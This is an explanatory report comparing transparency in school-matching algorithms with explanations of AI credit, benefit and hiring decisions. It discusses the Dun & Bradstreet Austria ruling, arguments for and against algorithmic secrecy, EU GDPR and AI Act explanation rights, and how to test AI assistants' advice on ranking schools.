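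The experiments on catching mistakes measured what people did, and some involved real money or real applications. But the participants were using an AI's advice to answer a question or judge somebody else, and they tended to accept too much of it. Someone an algorithm has turned down for a loan may instead reject a correct decision. That person also knows things a loan officer doesn't, such as whether the income on file is right, and has a much stronger motive to look for errors.

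None of these experiments directly tested whether explanations help people challenge decisions about themselves, so the results with skin photographs don't show that explanations can't help.

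## What carries over to AI decisions and what does not

Hardly anyone in the experiments on AI explanations had received a decision about themselves. Families in school choice were living with decisions about their own children, so their reactions could help fill that gap if a matching algorithm is enough like an AI system.

### The school systems side by side

| Place | Mechanism, and whether honest ranking was safe | What families were told | What researchers measured | Behaviour | Political support |
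|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston, before the 2005 vote | Boston mechanism; no | The rule, with official advice to be strategic | Application records | 19% ranked two oversubscribed schools on top | City replaced it, though one parents' group wanted to keep it |
| New Haven, to 2019 | Boston mechanism; no | Catalogue, school visits, counsellors | Beliefs, in home interviews | 32% put a school first that wasn't their favourite | District replaced it after the research |
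| Israel, from 2014 | Deferred acceptance; yes | The guarantee, many times | Lists and surveys | 19.5% of revealing lists contained the scholarship mistake | Departments adopted it unanimously; applicants were mostly satisfied |
| New York, from 2022 | Deferred acceptance; yes, fully so once the cap went in 2024 | Lottery numbers, later rated chances | Share of pupils unmatched | Unmatched share fell from 7% to about 4% | Protests in 2022, but the system stayed |
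| San Francisco, 2011 to 2018 | Apparently a variant of top trading cycles; uncertain | Little that the parents interviewed understood | Interviews, online posts, 2017 records | Parents swapped conflicting strategies | Board voted to replace it |
| Amsterdam, 2015 to 2018 | Deferred acceptance; yes | The rule, and that honest ranking was best | Simulated swaps and lotteries | Researchers assumed honesty | Lawsuit and petition, then a single lottery |
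| Amsterdam, from 2019 | Altered rule; no | Cutoffs withheld | Hypothetical choices | 80% chose honesty without odds, 57% with realistic odds | Complaints had prompted the change |
| Chile, from 2016 | Deferred acceptance; yes | Code, data and warnings about risky lists | Effect of the warnings | 21.6% of warned families near the threshold added schools | Lower house voted 111 to 28 to let schools choose some pupils |

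These places differ in much more than what they disclosed, and nobody measured understanding, behaviour, trust and error detection together in any of them. Researchers could isolate the effect of only one disclosure in the table, Chile's warnings.

More open systems don't clearly have more political support. Chile discloses more than any other system here and faces the strongest political challenge. Israeli applicants were satisfied with their match even though a noticeable share misreported their preferences. In San Francisco and Chile, much of the opposition was to segregation or the role of luck, and a better explanation would not have changed either.

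### Where the analogy breaks

A matching algorithm is a fixed public rule, and deferred acceptance also has a proved guarantee. A lender's model usually has neither a fixed public rule nor a guarantee. Its developers choose the training data and what the model should predict. Training sets how much each fact about an applicant counts, and retraining can change that. School cutoffs change every year too, but a family that learned in 2015 how to rank schools under deferred acceptance still has the right method. A loan applicant who learns that one more year in her job would have changed the decision may find that the next version of the model treats job tenure differently.

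Strategy-proofness also means only that people cannot gain by ranking schools dishonestly. It takes priorities as given, so it has not stopped parents from claiming a false address to get a higher priority. People who apply for a loan or a benefit usually submit only facts about their eligibility, with no ranking. Most research on school choice is about whether people rank honestly, so it has little relevance to loans or benefits. It is more relevant to jobs when a central system matches many candidates with many posts, as the US Army's does.

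School matching and credit scoring also differ in what counts as a mistake. A school assignment is correct if it follows the rule, but a credit model predicts whether an applicant will repay, so it can run as designed and still be wrong about her. The lender may never find out, because an applicant it refuses has no chance to show that she would have repaid. School cutoffs help families check whether officials applied the rule. A rejected borrower needs to know whether the lender applied its rule and whether the prediction was any good.

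School-matching rules are easier to explain than learned models, so failed explanations of them are a better guide to AI decisions than successful ones. In Gonczarowski and Heffetz's experiment, learning the steps of deferred acceptance barely helped people understand its guarantee. That rule fits on one page, so a full technical account of a learned model is unlikely to do better. When an explanation of a matching rule does work, it may work because the rule is simple. The problem of errors in the records carries over fully, since a clerk can mistype an applicant's income as easily as the school a student's sibling attends.

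### Four things to disclose

"Transparency" in school matching has covered four kinds of information: the procedure, a guarantee about the procedure, a person's own chances or the reasons for their assignment, and a way to check the result. Each has a rough counterpart in AI decisions.

| Disclosure | School place | Loan | Benefit | Job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Procedure | The steps and the priorities | Which data the model uses and what it predicts | The legal conditions, and when software flags a claim | What the software scores and who sees the score |
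| Guarantee | Honest ranking can't lead to a worse place | A better payment record never lowers the score | No payment stops until a caseworker has reviewed the claim | Identical answers get identical scores |
| Own chances or reasons | The odds of an offer, or the cutoff missed | What change would have led to approval | The condition not met, and the evidence | The requirement not met |
| Means to check | Cutoffs, or an outside auditor | The data on file, and audited error rates | The case file and an appeal | The data on file, and audited results by group |

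Guarantees are the hardest to reproduce. A developer can build some types of model so that a better payment record never lowers the score. That is a mathematical guarantee, but it covers only one input, and the applicant still has to guess about the rest. A promise that a caseworker reviews every claim can't be proved mathematically because it depends on what staff do, so somebody has to check that the reviews happen. Neither is as useful in practice as strategy-proofness, which lets a family know exactly what to do, which is to rank schools in its true order of preference.

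Chances and reasons share a row because they serve a similar purpose at different times. Chile's warnings helped because families received them before the deadline, when they could still add schools. A lender could do the same by estimating an applicant's chances before the formal application. A reason given after a refusal can help with an appeal or the next application, but by then the applicant has lost time and perhaps the flat or car the loan was for.

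### A refused phone contract

A real dispute in Austria shows how the four disclosures differ. A mobile operator refused a customer, known as CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit-scoring company Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), Dun & Bradstreet told CK that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". The score it sent her showed very good credit.

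Some invented numbers show why she had grounds for suspicion. Suppose the company rates three things from 0 to 100, and CK gets 90 for payment history, 80 for age and 40 for address. The operator accepts anyone who scores at least 60. With equal weighting, her score is

(90 + 80 + 40) / 3 = 70,

so the operator should have accepted her. Now suppose that the assessment behind the refusal really gave address 70% of the weight and the other two 15% each:

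0.15 × 90 + 0.15 × 80 + 0.70 × 40 = 53.5.

That explains the refusal, and it shows that the equal weighting she was told about was not what decided her case.

She would learn from an honest account of the procedure that the score depends on payment history, age and address, and that address counts most. She could then make sure the company has the right address. The company could also truthfully guarantee that a better payment record never lowers the score, because payment history has a positive weight. But this guarantee would be of little use to her, since even a perfect 100 for payment history would raise her score only to 55.

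The reason CK was refused is easier to use. With an address rating of 50 instead of 40, she would have scored 60.5 and got the contract. Telling her this is like telling Nora that her lottery number was 0.31 and the cutoff was 0.20. It may also make CK angrier, since she may think it wrong to judge her by where she lives. She would then be objecting to the rule itself, as many of the lottery's critics in Chile do.

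Checking the account is harder because, although CK can repeat the calculation and get 53.5, the company could have picked those weights afterwards to fit the refusal. She needs to see whether the same weights produced other people's scores. Since the three weights must add up to 1, she could usually work them out from her own ratings and score and those of one other customer. She could then test them on a third customer's figures.

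An expert appointed by the Viennese court handling CK's case wanted her to have something similar, including the formula, the value she received for each factor, and scores the company had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. With a simple formula, that might be enough to check her score. A learned model can have hundreds of inputs and no single weight for each, so an auditor would learn little from a few other people's scores and would have to run the model.

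### Does secrecy prevent gaming?

The usual argument for secrecy is that people would game the criteria if they knew them. If Dun & Bradstreet announced that address counted for 70% of a score, some customers would presumably give a relative's address in a better area. The Regulatory Review's *When Algorithmic Transparency Backfires* (2026) separates "audit transparency", which lets regulators see a system's design, data and outcomes, from "operational transparency", which shows the criteria to the people being judged. The worry about operational transparency is that people adapt to the criteria without getting any closer to what the criteria are supposed to measure.

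Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, reply that organisations invoke gaming far too readily. Building on the analysis in Cofone and Strandburg's *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy*, they argue that a disclosure seriously increases the risk only if all four of these conditions hold:

1. The criterion is a loose stand-in for what the organisation really wants to know.
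2. Applicants can change it.
3. Changing it is cheap enough to be worth their while.
4. Changing it doesn't make them more deserving of a favourable decision.

Ecuador's old school rule met all four conditions, since parents could obtain an electricity bill from a better area without moving house. Age fails the second condition. Debt fails the fourth, because a loan applicant who pays it off after learning that it counts against her has become a safer borrower. Disclosure can also help people correct a mistake. If a model refuses a reliable tenant because the household's bills are all in her husband's name, she can give the lender more accurate information by putting some in her own name.

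The system's accuracy also matters. A very accurate model is hard to game because its criteria are usually really connected to what it predicts. A very inaccurate one rejects so many deserving applicants that people who adapt to it may correct errors as often as they create them. The difficult cases are in between. Cofone and Strandburg accept that a secret, gameable system is sometimes the best available, when a fair, accurate and ungameable one would be too difficult or expensive to build.

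More broadly, they argue that the organisation asking for secrecy has interests of its own. They regard decision-makers, in government and in some private settings, as agents of the public who may use secrecy to hide bias or careless design. A system's error rates offer clues to whether this is happening. In lending, a false positive is a borrower who gets the loan and defaults. A lender whose model already produces many false positives is evidently not very worried about undeserved approvals, so it makes little sense for that lender to cite gaming as a reason for secrecy.

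One proposal is to tell different audiences different things. The public would get error rates and outcomes for each social group, neither of which helps anyone game the system, and would also learn how representative the training data are. Large unexplained differences between groups would create a presumption in favour of disclosing more. Independent auditors could examine the details and publish their findings without revealing trade secrets, and an expert government agency could review information that is unsafe to publish or that the public couldn't interpret. Where better-off applicants would be best placed to exploit a disclosure, the public might see only the parts that nobody can game.

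A lender can only estimate its false-negative rate, because it doesn't know how many of the people it refused would have repaid. Cofone and Strandburg answer that an organisation unable to estimate its errors shouldn't use the system for consequential decisions, and that outcomes for each group are visible anyway. That demand is reasonable, but a published rate for loans will still be partly guesswork. The proposal also protects the public better than it helps an individual. CK could know that a model wrongly refuses 5% of good applicants and still not know whether she was one of them, or whether her address was wrong. She also needs to see her own data and the reasons for her decision.

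They also incorrectly describe New York's school match as a process that officials don't disclose to parents and defend partly by citing gaming. The department explains the match and has shown families their lottery numbers since 2022, and none of its early reasons for withholding the numbers was about gaming.

Amsterdam is a better test of the argument. Its rule rewarded strategy after 2019, but the city had already used a strategy-proof alternative. The school boards' secrecy about cutoffs is therefore hard to defend, even by the standard that sometimes permits secrecy. Few organisations that use learned models have a strategy-proof alternative ready.

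Secrecy also hinders some people more than others. Sax and Wang (2025), in *From threat to opportunity*, note that technology companies often cite gaming to justify their reluctance to be transparent, and describe a business model they call "gaming-the-system-as-a-service". If help with gaming is for sale, secrecy mainly disadvantages people who can't or won't pay for it. Boston had a similar problem without paid help, since members of the West Zone Parents Group knew how to play the old mechanism and many other parents did not.

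### What European law requires

CK's case depended on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a fully automated process makes a decision that significantly affects them. The CJEU ruled that this amounts to a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the person's data. The explanation is meant to let people contest the decision, whether or not it makes them trust the company.

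The court held that a company can't comply by handing over a complex formula or by describing every step of the calculation in detail, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. It suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far a change in her data would have altered the result. The experiments on deferred acceptance support the court's doubts about step-by-step accounts. But telling the person what would have changed the result doesn't let her check whether the company has told the truth.

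On that question, CK got only part of what the expert had proposed. She has a right to see the data held about her and the credit profile that led to the refusal. If that profile differs from the one the company sent her, the company must explain the difference. If the company says that a fuller answer would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the material to a court or a data protection authority, which then decides how much she may see. This process resembles an outside audit of a school match. An Austrian law generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret, but the court held that EU law doesn't allow such a blanket rule.

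National courts have since had to work out the details. PPC Land's *Austrian court mandates greater transparency in automated credit decisions* describes a credit agency that denied making automated decisions. The court found that calculating a credit score counts as an automated decision when other companies rely substantially on the score. A court in Wiesbaden, Germany, ordered the credit bureau SCHUFA to explain which factors produced one person's score of 85.96%.

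In June 2026, Austria's Supreme Administrative Court took a narrower view of a different right, the ordinary right to see one's data. According to PPC Land's *Statistical credit score inputs fall outside GDPR, Austrian court rules*, it held that the general economic statistics fed into a score are not the customer's personal data, so he couldn't demand them under that right. The court left open whether the bureau must disclose them when it explains the logic of the score.

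The GDPR right doesn't depend on whether a system uses AI. So it probably covers a European city's matching algorithm too, at least where software assigns the places and no official reviews them individually.

#### Article 86 and its uncertain start

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds another right to explanation. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on a high-risk AI system's output and the decision significantly affects someone in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must then explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. High-risk uses include many systems for recruitment, credit scoring, public benefits and education. Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86* points out that the right applies even if a person makes the final decision, whereas the GDPR's rules on automated decisions cover only fully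 automated ones.

The start date of this right is less clear. *Article 113* of the Act sets a general start date of 2 August 2026. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main rules for high-risk systems in areas such as education, credit and employment to 2 December 2027. The amendment does not change or mention Article 86. Going by the wording of the law, the right to an explanation has therefore applied since August 2026.

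But the provisions that define which systems are high-risk are among those postponed. A lender could argue that no system legally counts as high-risk until December 2027, so the right in Article 86 does not yet apply to any system. A rejected customer could reply that legislators would have postponed Article 86 too if they had wanted to delay it. The customer's argument fits the text better, but without a court ruling the right may be hard to use before the end of 2027.

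Public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to bring their existing high-risk systems into compliance. Other systems already in use when the high-risk rules take effect are covered only if their design later changes significantly. A lender could therefore keep an old credit model outside the Act for years, depending largely on whether routine retraining counts as a significant change.

#### Is a matching algorithm an "AI system"?

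The European Commission's guidance page *Education and vocational training* lists automated school assignment as an example of a high-risk use under the Act. The system in the example assigns pupils to public schools using home addresses, catchment boundaries, available places and where siblings go to school. The Commission classes this as profiling, so a city can't claim the exemption for systems that do only minor or preparatory work. The Commission published fuller draft guidelines on high-risk uses in May 2026, with comments open until 23 June, according to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026).

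That example sounds much like the systems in Boston or Amsterdam. But the Act covers only AI systems, which must be able to infer from their inputs how to produce an output. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) repeat the Act's statement that the definition should not cover systems based on "rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations". Deferred acceptance seems to be such a system, because officials choose the priorities and the steps, and the software carries them out.

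The guidelines also give some support to the opposite view. Under them, a system can count as AI without learning from data if it reasons from rules and facts that experts have encoded. The operations listed for such systems include "sorting, searching, matching, chaining", though "matching" there probably means comparing facts with rules, as an early medical expert system did, rather than matching pupils to schools. The rank-minimising mechanism is a harder case, because it searches for the best total result. The guidelines include some search and optimisation methods, but Reed Smith's *European Commission publishes guidelines on the definition of an AI system* lists basic data processing, classical heuristics and aids to mathematical optimisation among the exclusions.

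The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question. The more natural reading is that plain deferred acceptance is not an AI system, and that the Commission's school example concerns systems that meet the definition for some other reason, such as a learned component. On that reading, families would have no right under Article 86 to an explanation of a rule that is much easier to explain than most of the systems the article covers. They would have to rely on the GDPR or on the education authority's willingness to explain the rule.

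### AI advice on school rankings

Parents can now ask an AI assistant the questions they used to ask other parents, including how to rank schools on their list. The Commission's education guidance leaves most such tools outside the high-risk category. Its examples are a platform that recommends courses to secondary-school students and a university chatbot that answers questions about admission. Both inform applicants without deciding who gets in, but a child can still lose a place because of bad advice about how to rank schools.

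This advice is unusually easy to test because a strategy-proof mechanism has a provably safe way to order a list, whereas there is often no agreed answer to whether someone should take a job or move house. A tester could start with the earlier example of three children and give the assistant the priorities and the other children's lists.

| Situation | Right advice |
|---|---|
| Deferred acceptance, no cap: Ana prefers X, Y, Z but has little chance at X | Rank X, Y, Z |
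| Boston mechanism, same preferences and priorities | Rank Y first, which gets her Y instead of Z |
| Deferred acceptance with a two-school cap: Cal prefers Y, X, Z | List Y and Z, in that order |
| Deferred acceptance, no cap: a parent fears that adding a safe school will hurt the child's chance at the favourite | Add it at the bottom |

Honest ranking is the right advice in the first case and caution is right in the second, so an assistant that always gives the same advice would get one of them wrong. Current models can follow the algorithm's steps, so they are more likely to make mistakes by reasoning correctly from the wrong rule. For example, an assistant that relied on an article from before October 2024 could tell a New York family to save places on its school list, even though the list no longer has a length limit.

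The test should also use questions that worried parents ask. A parent who asks, "My daughter has a terrible lottery number, so which safe school should we put first?" assumes that a safe school belongs at the top. A helpful answer for a New York family would correct that assumption and suggest adding safer schools lower down. Under the Boston mechanism, families don't know each other's lists in practice, so a good assistant would admit that its advice depends on a forecast of those lists. If many families followed the same forecast, they could fill the school that the assistant had called safe.

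An AI assistant can give correct answers that families misread or ignore. In Guillen and Hing's experiment, advice from a third party reduced honest ranking even when it was correct. A convincing AI assistant might have the same effect, so researchers should compare the lists families submit with and without its help. They should record added schools separately from changes in order, because adding a suitable school usually improves a list, but moving it above a preferred one never does under a strategy-proof mechanism. Until a family has seen such results for the assistant it uses, it would be safer to let the assistant suggest schools to visit and to follow the education department's instructions on how to rank them.
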